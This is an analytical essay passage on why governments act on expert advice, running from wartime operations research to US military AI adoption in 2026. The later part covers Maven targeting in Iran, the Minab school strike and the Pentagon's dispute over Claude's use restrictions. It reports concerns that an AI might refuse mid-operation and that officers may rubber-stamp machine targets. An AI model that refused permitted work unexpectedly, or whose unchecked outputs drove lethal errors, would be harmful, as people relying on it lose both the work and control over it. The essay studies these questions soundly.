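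Posen and Rosen disagree about British air defence. According to Rosen's *Winning the Next War*, the RAF could absorb radar so easily because it had built its warning and control system before civilians intervened in 1937. Campbell quotes letters from July 1936 in which the Air Staff was eager to help with Tizard's trials, which supports Rosen's view.

New careers take years to create, so Rosen explains wartime innovation by a new measure of success instead. The British Army in the First World War did not see the value of the tank until it began judging attacks by how many men it lost in them. Staffs then have to collect the right figures, and he thinks this usually takes so long that the results come late in the war. His account fits operations research well. Coastal Command started counting kills per attack, the Eighth Air Force started measuring how many bombs fell within 1,000 feet of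 the aiming point, and both used the figures to improve. In Vietnam the Army used the body count. The Systems Analysis office had a better measure, the share of fights that the enemy chose, but Westmoreland did not use it to run his campaign.

However, a new measure doesn't guarantee a new policy. In 1941, Butt gave Bomber Command an excellent measure, the distance between its aircraft and their targets, and the Air Ministry responded by choosing larger targets.

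Rosen would not call most of these cases major innovations, a term he keeps for changes that make a main branch of a service fight differently and drop or downgrade some of its traditional missions. Doing an accepted job better is only a reform. Setting depth charges to explode at a shallower depth was a reform, so it is no surprise that Coastal Command accepted it quickly. But widening a hatch was also a reform, and so was sending Liberators to protect convoys, which Coastal Command was already doing with other aircraft.

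### The price of a change

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that fewer states adopt a military innovation when it requires more money to buy or build, or more change in how military organisations recruit, train and operate. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he extends the argument to artificial intelligence and warns that using it well in war could require a good deal of organisational change.

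This best explains what happens after officials accept advice. Coastal Command accepted the 25-foot setting but had to wait for a fuse. The Air Force revised its war plans within a year but took much longer to change the daily routines that got its bombers off the ground.

Horowitz's theory explains refusals much less well. Sending no more troops to Vietnam would have cost less than sending 45,000 and required no retraining. But Horowitz was trying to explain how methods of war spread between states, not why a president ignores his own analysts.

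Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that the great intelligence failures came mainly from the psychology of leaders and seldom from analysts missing the evidence. Leaders, he wrote, "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". They have little time, the evidence is usually ambiguous, and a non-expert can't easily judge between experts who disagree. Churchill had to make such a judgment when Tizard disputed Cherwell's arithmetic.

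An adviser can also lose credibility. The Israeli high command thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than it did that October. No attack came in May, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, then could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Even a successful warning can look like a mistake, because an enemy who has lost the advantage of surprise may call off the attack.

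In Vietnam, leaders could choose among conflicting estimates. Betts notes that the CIA was already criticising the results of air strikes in Laos in June 1964, but it also produced more optimistic papers, and Bundy drew Johnson's attention to one of them in June 1965. Betts concludes that analysis and decision constantly influence each other rather than happening in sequence. That is a fair objection to dividing uptake into access, belief, decision and execution, because policy can shape an estimate before any decision-maker reads it, as it did when the CIA gave way over the size of the enemy's forces.

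Psychology does not explain well why the same person acts on one finding and not on another. President Johnson heard much the same argument about attrition in July 1967 and in March 1968. By March, his circumstances had changed, and refusing more troops had become the easier choice.

### Same advisers, different answers

Three comparisons are more useful than the rest because the advisers stayed the same.

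The Admiralty enlarged its convoys on Blackett's advice, but his case for sending Liberators to the Atlantic was delayed for a year while the services argued over it. McCue thinks Blackett's analysis was sound in both cases. The Admiralty controlled the size of its convoys and had to give up only a rule it had believed in, whereas the bombers had to come from Bomber Command, which wanted to keep them.

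RAND's analysts failed to persuade the Air Force about Polaris, the Navy's missile, but McNamara was responsible for both services and lost nothing by moving money between them. The government had also changed, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of his position.

In 1966 McNamara accepted the JASON scientists' proposals to build a barrier and cut back the bombing, but he had the authority only to build the barrier. Cutting back the bombing was up to Johnson, and it meant a quarrel with the Joint Chiefs.

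In all three comparisons, governments acted quickly on advice when it reached someone who could order the change and would lose little by ordering it. Only the decision-maker's own losses mattered. The Air Force lost a lot from Polaris, but it was not making the decision. In the case of the fighters for France, the decision-maker had a lot to lose by refusing an ally on 16 May, but much less on 19 May, when the Germans were overrunning the airfields.

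RAND's analysts seem to have learned something similar from experience. *Defense Decisions* (1961), a RAND paper, admits that operations research had "a spotty record" on complex questions of national defence. It adds that analysts had sometimes designed a system that dominated the planned one, meaning it was at least as good in every respect and better in some. Nobody has to give up much to accept such a system. The bases study came close to proposing one. Wohlstetter held that a good systems analysis should start and end with the Air Force's own objectives, although it might refine them along the way.

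Schlesinger tells an old joke about a farmer who turns down a technique that would raise his output by 10 per cent, saying, "I'm only farming half as well as I know how to, right now." Better advice would not have helped the farmer much, and Schlesinger thought most of the government was like him. It already knew how to cut waste, but somebody always stood to lose from the cut.

The delay in widening the Lancaster's escape hatch is harder to explain, because it lasted two years even though a wider hatch threatened nobody's strategy. Perhaps O'Loughlin's figures never reached anyone who could order the change, since Dyson says the head of the section told the commander-in-chief only what he wanted to hear. Or Bomber Command may have known about the problem and done nothing. It isn't clear from Dyson's account which happened.

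### Who kept the records

Much of the evidence that wartime advice worked comes from the people who gave it. Morse's group reported on its own success with the fleet, and Larnder kept Coastal Command's failings out of anything outsiders would read. When an officer turned down advice given in conversation, there was often no written record of it.

Uneven survival of records could greatly distort estimates of how often commanders took advice. Suppose that analysts produce 100 findings and commanders adopt 50 of them. If records survive for 80 per cent of the adopted findings but only 20 per cent of the others, a historian will find 40 that were adopted and 10 that were not, and will conclude that commanders took four-fifths of the advice.

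The record of Vietnam is probably biased the other way. McNamara commissioned a history of how the war had gone wrong, and the Systems Analysis office's articles, including their unwelcome findings, survive in print. Few people have looked for the small suggestions that officers in Saigon accepted. So the difference in uptake between the two wars is probably smaller than it looks.

Theories of innovation have the same problem of missing failures. Isaacson and his colleagues tested theirs on the Israeli army, the North Vietnamese army and the Chaco War of the 1930s, all of which they acknowledge were successes. Such a test can't show whether armies that failed to innovate had the same advantages. Rosen did better because he included failures, such as the Royal Navy's aircraft carriers.

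Twelve cases are also too few to test every combination of even four conditions: a recipient with authority, a small loss, quick feedback and a real danger of defeat. Each can be present or absent, which makes sixteen combinations. The cases are not well varied either, since most of Coastal Command's successes had all four conditions. Authority combined with a small loss has the best support among these cases, but that support comes mainly from the three sets of advisers who got different answers, which is weak support for a general rule.

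The rule can also easily become true by definition, because whenever a leader refuses good advice, a historian can decide afterwards that he must have had a lot to lose. To test the rule, someone would have to write down the likely losses before the decision, in things like aircraft, budgets and public promises.

The rule would be in doubt if a president or commander abandoned his own declared strategy within a few months because analysts had shown that it was failing, without the pressure of a defeat, election or deadline. The Admiralty's reversal on convoys is the closest case in the table, but it did not require the navy to give up ships or money. A file showing that the head of Bomber Command had read O'Loughlin's figures in 1943 and done nothing about the hatch would also count against the rule.

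## How fast armed forces are taking up AI

By September 2026 more than 100,000 people in the US military were using the Maven Smart System, twice as many as in January. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports these figures, which James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave at a conference. Maven is a decision-support system built by the software company Palantir. It gathers information and proposes options, while a person formally makes the decision. The US military used it to plan strikes on some 13,000 targets in Iran earlier in 2026.

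### Nine years to 100,000 users

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon team of about 45 people. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the team wanted software to search drone video for militants' hideouts because analysts had far more video than they could watch. In 2018 Google employees publicly protested their company's part in the project. The US Army was trying out an early version of the Maven Smart System by 2020.

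Two years later the Pentagon tried to move parts of Project Maven from its intelligence office to its Chief Digital and AI Office. When the financial year began on 1 October 2022, Congress had passed only a stopgap budget, which held spending at the old level and provided no money for the move. Margaret Palmieri, the AI office's deputy head, told a symposium that this was the only thing holding up the whole transition, so by her account doubts about the software were not a cause (Demarest 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

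In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five of the military's main commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025. Maven had about 50,000 users by January 2026, after almost nine years, and added another 50,000 in about eight months.

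Mazol put the recent growth down to the war with Iran, which began at the end of February. An order from Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, also helped. In March he told military leaders to make Maven a program of record, a formal programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. The Marine Corps widened its licence on 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. By then the Pentagon was also using Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, as Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

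Mazol and Stanley had reasons to make Maven sound popular. Mazol, for example, used the same talk to ask Congress to pay for government-owned data centres. A count of users also does not show how often they log in or whether they act on what they see. But the growth is too large for salesmanship alone to explain.

Both men now worry about a shortage of computing power. The Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, so it needs secure ones of its own. Stanley said his biggest fear used to be the adversary, but was now that his office would not keep up with demand. Coastal Command was in a similar position in early 1942, when its officers had accepted the shallow depth setting but were still waiting for a fuse.

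### From data to a strike

Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications, ship and flight tracks, and intelligence reports, and shows them on one screen. Its image-recognition software then picks out and labels possible targets.

An officer can ask Maven for a list of targets of one kind, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by importance. Late in 2024 Palantir added Anthropic's language model, Claude, to help with this. For each target, Maven finds the unit best placed to attack it and drafts a plan covering the direction of attack and the weapons. An officer who approves the plan can send it on from the same screen. After the strike, Maven reviews the damage reports and produces a new list, all within minutes.

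*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, warns against imagining a single algorithm that turns raw data into approved targets. Maven is a platform that runs many tools, including ones that estimate civilian damage, and some are much more automated than others. Several Western forces require "appropriate" human judgment, which leaves them free to decide how closely a person must check each step.

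The four steps a finding must pass through are all much shorter here than they were in 1941. The data and the person who decides are in the same system, and execution is a message to a unit already armed and in position. Feedback is also quick, but the officer learns from it only whether a building is still standing, not whether destroying it brought the war closer to its purpose.

### The air war on Iran

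The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On 8 April the White House said they had hit more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These included over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence sites and 1,450 industrial sites.

The daily average is better evidence of what Maven can do than the first day's total. Planners usually prepare the opening strikes of an air war in advance, so many of the first 1,000 targets were probably already identified before the war. Keeping up an average of 340 targets a day for over five weeks requires finding new ones while the enemy moves and hides.

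Craig Jones, who studies military targeting at Newcastle University, said that strikes on this scale and at this speed would have been almost impossible without AI (Angelo, 2026, *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*). RUSI's researchers also doubt that people alone could have kept up the pace. They are probably right, but the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what its AI tools had produced in the war. To measure uptake properly, we would need to know how many of the 13,000 targets came from Maven's lists and how many proposals officers turned down. Even then, a 99 per cent approval rate, for example, could mean either that the proposals were excellent or that nobody was really checking them.

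The Pentagon released figures on its use of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, peak daily use rose by 4,425 per cent and reached about 20 billion tokens. If both figures describe the same peak, daily use had previously peaked at about 440 million. A person who uses AI heavily to write code might use 250,000 tokens a day, so 20 billion equals the daily use of 80,000 such people. This shows that staffs were turning to language models on a large scale, but token counts are a poor measure of uptake, because a program that rereads long reports all night uses many tokens even if nobody opens the result.

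US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, came closest to repeating what Blackett did. When the war started, its leaders moved data scientists from a separate building onto the floor of the operations centre. Officers brought them problems, and the scientists had 24 hours to build a first working version of a tool. They built about 33 in the first two weeks, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). One picked out diplomatic cables that might affect the command's routes, such as those about permission to fly over a country. Another took about 15 seconds to produce the commander's morning report on what had moved in the past day and what was late, a job that had taken four or five people hours.

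One day from problem to prototype is faster than anything in the wartime record. But these tools mostly told the commander what his own forces were doing, which Blackett considered only the first half of the job. This account comes from the command's data chief, who said that some of the prototypes are still in use, so others presumably are not.

Like the body count in Vietnam, the count of targets struck measures effort more than success. *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026), written by two critics of the Pentagon, cites the 1991 Gulf War, when the military and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Congress's auditors later found that each target destroyed had taken, on average, 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones.

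### The school at Minab

According to preliminary findings, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab on the first day. Estimates of the death toll range from just over 170 to nearly 200, and most of the dead were children. The building had once belonged to a military base next door.

People disagree about what part AI played. Klare reports that a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that intelligence maps did not show the building had been converted to civilian use, and that the school had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. Klare considers AI's role unclear. RUSI's researchers also blame people for failing to update the data, and add that the Pentagon had cut back the offices meant to prevent civilian harm.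 They think AI tools were almost certainly involved in preparing the strike.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Somebody failed to correct the map, and software that combines data from many sources will pass on a mistake in one of them. The reviewing officer is supposed to catch it. If 100 officers each spend ten hours a day checking targets, they can spend almost three hours on each target when there are 340 a day, but only one hour when there are 1,000. Even three hours will not help if the officer checks the target against the same outdated map.

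Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, another London institute, fears that approval could become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one should not. Experiments on trust in machines can test how strong this tendency is. Nobody outside the military knows how carefully officers checked the lists of targets in Iran. Stanley has argued that people and machines checking each other will make fewer mistakes than either would alone. He may be right about the rate of mistakes, but the number also depends on how many targets there are. If the error rate were 1 per cent, a list of 13,000 targets would include 130 wrong ones.

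### Deciding how to bomb and deciding whether to

The officials who praised Maven were describing what it did after President Trump had chosen war. Picking a radar station and matching it with an aircraft are tactical decisions, and arranging several hundred such strikes a day is an operational one. The decision to attack Iran was strategic, and Maven's speed at finding targets doesn't show how Trump handled advice on it. Judging that would require comparing the predictions from intelligence assessments and war games before 28 February with what he then ordered, as historians have done with the SIGMA games and the bombing of North Vietnam.

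Stanley made a similar distinction in September, when he said his office was really good at tactical uses but not at connecting the supply chain, all the way back to the factories, to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days. He also said the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars would last. At the rate of the Iran campaign, a 180-day war would involve about 62,000 targets, and someone would have had to order the missiles for them years before. Hitch wrote about this kind of problem in 1955. AI has so far made the fastest progress on problems more like Blackett's, where the forces already exist and results come back within hours.

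### "AI-first" and "super intelligence"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting institution. Three days later he launched a strategy built around seven "Pace-Setting Projects", meant to put AI into areas such as battlefield decisions, intelligence and business systems within months instead of years. Abou-Elias and Hartung object that his memorandum gave no real guidance on obeying the laws of war or giving Congress time to oversee the changes.

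The strategy also used the budget to change behaviour, much as McNamara had. According to RUSI, a military exercise that does not include AI can now face a review by the officials who control programme costs. This will get AI into exercises, but officers may not learn to use it well. Schlesinger's warning about agencies learning the language of systems analysis without its spirit applies here too.

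Hegseth's order probably had little effect on how Maven performed in Iran. The war began 50 days after the order, when Maven had already existed for almost nine years. The order more likely affected how quickly new users got access afterwards.

In September Trump ordered all federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in official documents and job titles. The new name marks no new technological milestone and changes no existing regulations, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Researchers normally reserve the term for hypothetical systems that exceed human intelligence in general. But the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, already used the new name in a December warning, which referred to "super intelligence (SI) companies" (EconoTimes, *NSA Urges National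 Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). A minister who hears that his department has adopted super intelligence could easily think he is getting better advice than he is.

The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, and its redesigned website now names only two of its leaders. In November, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven programme. This matters for uptake as well as accountability, because an officer who finds that Maven keeps proposing bad targets needs to know whom to tell.

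### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first company to get a leading AI model onto the Pentagon's classified systems. Its contracts prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, but Hegseth wanted the Pentagon to be free to use AI for anything lawful. Their dispute overlapped with the war. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) bases its account of the dispute on a court opinion, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) covers the ruling.

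| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts | Bot Mutiny |
| 24 February | He gives Anthropic three days to accept them | Bot Mutiny |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses | Bot Mutiny |
| 28 February | The air war on Iran begins | Klare |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply chain risk | Bot Mutiny |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders staff to remove Claude within 180 days, or by 2 September | Bot Mutiny |
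| Early April | The 38 days of bombing end | Breaking Defense |
| 25 September | An appeals court upholds Hegseth's decision by two votes to one | Reuters |

Trump had also told federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. The military used Claude in the attack on Iran anyway, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Angelo cites. The government had fallen out with Anthropic within days, but it could not remove Claude from its systems that fast. RUSI's researchers describe removing it as a slow separation of staff, equipment and knowledge.

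Hegseth had a serious argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail, and the court's majority accepted it. Commanders need to know before a battle what a supplier's software will refuse to do. The court rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon was punishing it for its views on AI safety. Anthropic also claimed that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, and it was considering an appeal to the full court.

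The Pentagon gave up Claude, a model it relied on, because it would not accept Anthropic's conditions. The quality of Claude's answers was not in dispute. The Pentagon could do so because OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI quickly agreed to supply their own models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal by the end of August. If only one company had an adviser better than any human, Hegseth would have had to accept its terms, force it to change them or do without the adviser.

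### Weaknesses in encryption

The laboratories also reported findings of their own to the government. Much of the encryption that protects banking and messages depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government and did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

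*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in private talks over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it. According to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制*, Reuters reported that Anthropic had paused in October and Google in November.

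On 2 December the NSA told everyone who runs or supplies national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand quantum computers. VandeHei found that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. So the government issued a public warning at most about six months after first hearing of the problem.

This is quick for a matter of national security, but several things made it easy. The NSA employs many of the world's best codebreakers, so it was well placed to check the mathematics, which no one can do with a forecast about a war. The findings also supported an existing policy. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that an executive order earlier in the year had already moved the federal deadline for the change from 2035 to 2030. Finally, the companies bore most of the burden of the pause, so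 the NSA, which had the standing to ask for it, gave up little by asking. The same was true in the quickest of the historical cases.

Carrying out the decision will take far longer than making it did, because someone has to find every place where a system uses the old encryption and replace equipment that cannot be updated. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while federal agencies have until 2030.

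The new methods may not last either. In the week of the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research that weakened the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards without breaking them, and it is now "somewhat less confident" in both over the long run. The government is therefore hurrying agencies towards methods that they may have to replace again. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses that the government was referring to were unrelated to this research. Otto links the warning to the research, but the companies are in a better position to know what they reported.

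The NSA is considering further rules, including security clearances for sensitive cryptographic research and limits on what commercial users can do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the rules would fail because foreign companies could do the same research freely. Reuters also cited an estimate that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, Anthropic's pause of nearly two months was long enough to use up most of the American lead in this field.

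VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. An intelligence agency might therefore be the first part of the government to see a model that gave superhuman advice, and could decide who else got to use it.

### Other armed forces and civilian agencies

Other countries' forces are also taking up AI, though it is harder to say how fast. RUSI's researchers list China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain among the states whose forces now rely on AI in targeting, but give no dates or numbers of users. Israel reportedly used AI to identify Hamas targets in Gaza before it joined the attack on Iran. Russia and Ukraine both have frontline drones that can operate with some autonomy, which they need because jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A British or other European force that wants software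 like Maven must decide how far to depend on American suppliers, and the quarrel with Anthropic is a new reason to hesitate.

American civilian agencies have been much slower than the Pentagon to adopt AI. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) estimated that the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts, although it has historically had less than half of federal spending on information technology. Relative to IT spending, it therefore bought at least 2.3 times as much AI as the civilian agencies, and at least nine times as much at the upper estimate. Private employers were four times as likely as public ones to mention AI in a job advertisement.

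These figures are from April 2025 and are probably out of date. Even by then, the number of AI uses that civilian agencies disclosed had more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. But the causes of slow adoption Vaintrob identified do not go away quickly. Agencies have old computer systems, slow purchasing rules and too few technical staff. Officials who try something new also take a risk for little reward, a problem Schlesinger would have recognised.

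Vaintrob's main worry about slow adoption is that an agency may put off AI for years and then adopt it in a crisis, with no experience of its own and no time for testing. The Pentagon doubled Maven's users during and after a war, but it had been working on the system since 2017. A foreign ministry or treasury that turned to AI for advice in an emergency would have much less experience to draw on.

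## Whether officials follow advice from machines and forecasters

The Pentagon has not said how often officers follow Maven's proposals. Experiments on small decisions can measure how often people follow a machine's advice and, because the researchers know which advice was right, whether they should have. People may follow bad advice from a machine, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice, which is called algorithm aversion.

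People have died both because crews trusted a machine that was wrong and because they rejected one that was right. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile system mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile, and its crew trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the cruiser USS Vincennes as an example of the opposite mistake. In 1988 its combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the reading and shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

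### What pushes people each way

Knowing more about AI does not steadily improve people's judgment of it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. As Horowitz and Kahn had predicted, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Most ministers probably know a little about AI, which would put them in the group that trusted it too much.

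A machine's record also affects how closely people check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Pfaff's *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. People would therefore tend to stop checking an adviser better than any human, and they would usually be right to, since most of their corrections would make its advice worse.

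*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. They forgave the human's mistakes more easily. David Elazar met similar reluctance in October 1973, after his warning that May had seemed wrong.

The effect of time pressure is less clear. A rushed officer has a good reason to let the machine decide, but the crew of the Vincennes overruled theirs even though they were rushed. High stakes seem to make people more cautious about algorithms, according to the research that Horowitz and Kahn built on.

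### Cadets, soldiers and senior officers

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then suggested an answer, which was wrong about half the time, and the person could change their own answer.

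In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could settle the question, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. In only the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when they said it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made no significant difference.

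Both groups also failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably much too high, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer and the cadet had no reason to switch. If 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 trials including those rounds, and Kahn and colleagues count 516.

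The AI would have been right in about 258 of the 516 trials, and the cadets switched in 29 of those. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the easy rounds, the AI correctly contradicted them about 59 times, so by this rough estimate they accepted only about half of its good corrections. They accepted about a tenth of its bad ones. That is decent judgment for decisions made in seven or ten seconds.

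West Point teaches cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this probably helped, though they could not prove it. The public sample also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz says the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military now.

An Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), came closer to what Maven's users do. Three researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy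 collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias.

Adding three pieces of source data to each scenario closed the gap in the second experiment, according to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). This is encouraging if the sources are independent. But if all three rely on one outdated map, as may have happened at Minab, they will reassure the officer without making the target any more likely to be genuine.

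The Israeli result is hard to reconcile with press reports that operators in Gaza approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. But soldiers may also take more care when researchers are watching than they do during a war, and Shereshevsky warns against relying on a single study. A preference for human sources isn't necessarily a mistake, because an officer who knows nothing about a machine's record is right to ask for more evidence.

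The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations that recorded what military participants chose to do, whereas earlier research had relied on surveys. The simulations suggested that some users may give a machine's data no weight, contrary to most researchers' assumption that people give it at least some.

There is less evidence about senior officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology, and rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the least precise technology and 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also trusted the AI more when it gathered intelligence than when it carried out strikes,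 and more when international rules governed its use.

Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers were rating a technology that an army was already using in a war. They received no advice about whether to fight that war, so the survey can't show whether they would have followed such advice.

### Experts in imaginary crises

An exercise at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, concerned a strategic decision. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, asked a group of technology and regional experts to imagine that China had blockaded Taiwan and that they had an AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

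The experts immediately wanted to know how the assistant worked, why it recommended what it did, and how its advice compared with that of the people around the table. The AI's advice became one more opinion they had to assess before trusting it. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could slow a decision down. But they also saw a danger that even very experienced experts might feel pressure to go along with the AI, and one participant compared having it in the room to having Henry Kissinger there.

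*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), which proposes ways for commanders to trust advice that nobody can explain, cites the exercise as showing that "leaders hesitated". The participants were experts playing leaders, and Chivvis and Kavanagh do not say how many there were. The assistant was imaginary and had no record to examine, so questioning it was sensible. The exercise is little evidence of how long leaders would keep questioning an assistant that had been right for five years.

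Christopher Whyte, a political scientist, recruited almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia for a simulated crisis involving interference by a foreign government, according to the VCU Wilder School, where he teaches. The school also describes two related simulations he ran with military and policy professionals, using three versions of a crisis: no AI, AI as an aid, and AI with authority to act. It reports that participants hesitated and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. When it was only an aid, they behaved much as they would in any crisis.

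Whyte's finding suggests that governments will accept AI more easily as an adviser than as a commander, but they still might not take its advice. People who behave as usual when they have an AI aid may do so because they pay it little attention.

Other studies have compared how people and language models play the same war game. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) had 214 national security experts and, separately, language models play a crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and with how the researchers set up the discussion. By contrast, in *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from NSI, a national security institute at George Mason University, the human security council kept escalating a Taiwan crisis, while the AI council played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

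These models are now far behind the best ones, so the results are a poor guide to what AI would advise today. The disagreement between the two studies matters more, because a president who asked two AI systems about Taiwan might get opposite answers and have to choose between them, as Churchill had to choose between the advice of Cherwell and Tizard. Neither study showed an AI's advice to the human players, so neither tested whether they would follow it.

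### Planning with AI at staff college

In the 2024–25 academic year, the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, gave a few students a language model for four of its five planning exercises. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports the results, based on the supplier's usage records and surveys of the students.

Students used the model most at the start, when they were working out what their mission involved, and less when they had to choose between plans. They also used it more outside their own speciality. An artillery officer was much keener to consult it when he was assigned to plan supplies. In the year's largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields, and those who consulted the model often learned nothing new from it. Others gave up because they could not get useful answers. When students had questions, they usually asked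 each other.

Consulting the model on subjects outside one's expertise was reasonable when it knew less than an expert. With a superhuman adviser the same habit would be harmful, because the people most able to act on its advice would be the least likely to ask for it. A foreign minister's Russia specialists, for example, would consult it about Peru rather than Russia. Chapa and Cantu recommend making teams compare their work with the AI's at fixed points in the planning. That would get the advice read, but not necessarily carried out.

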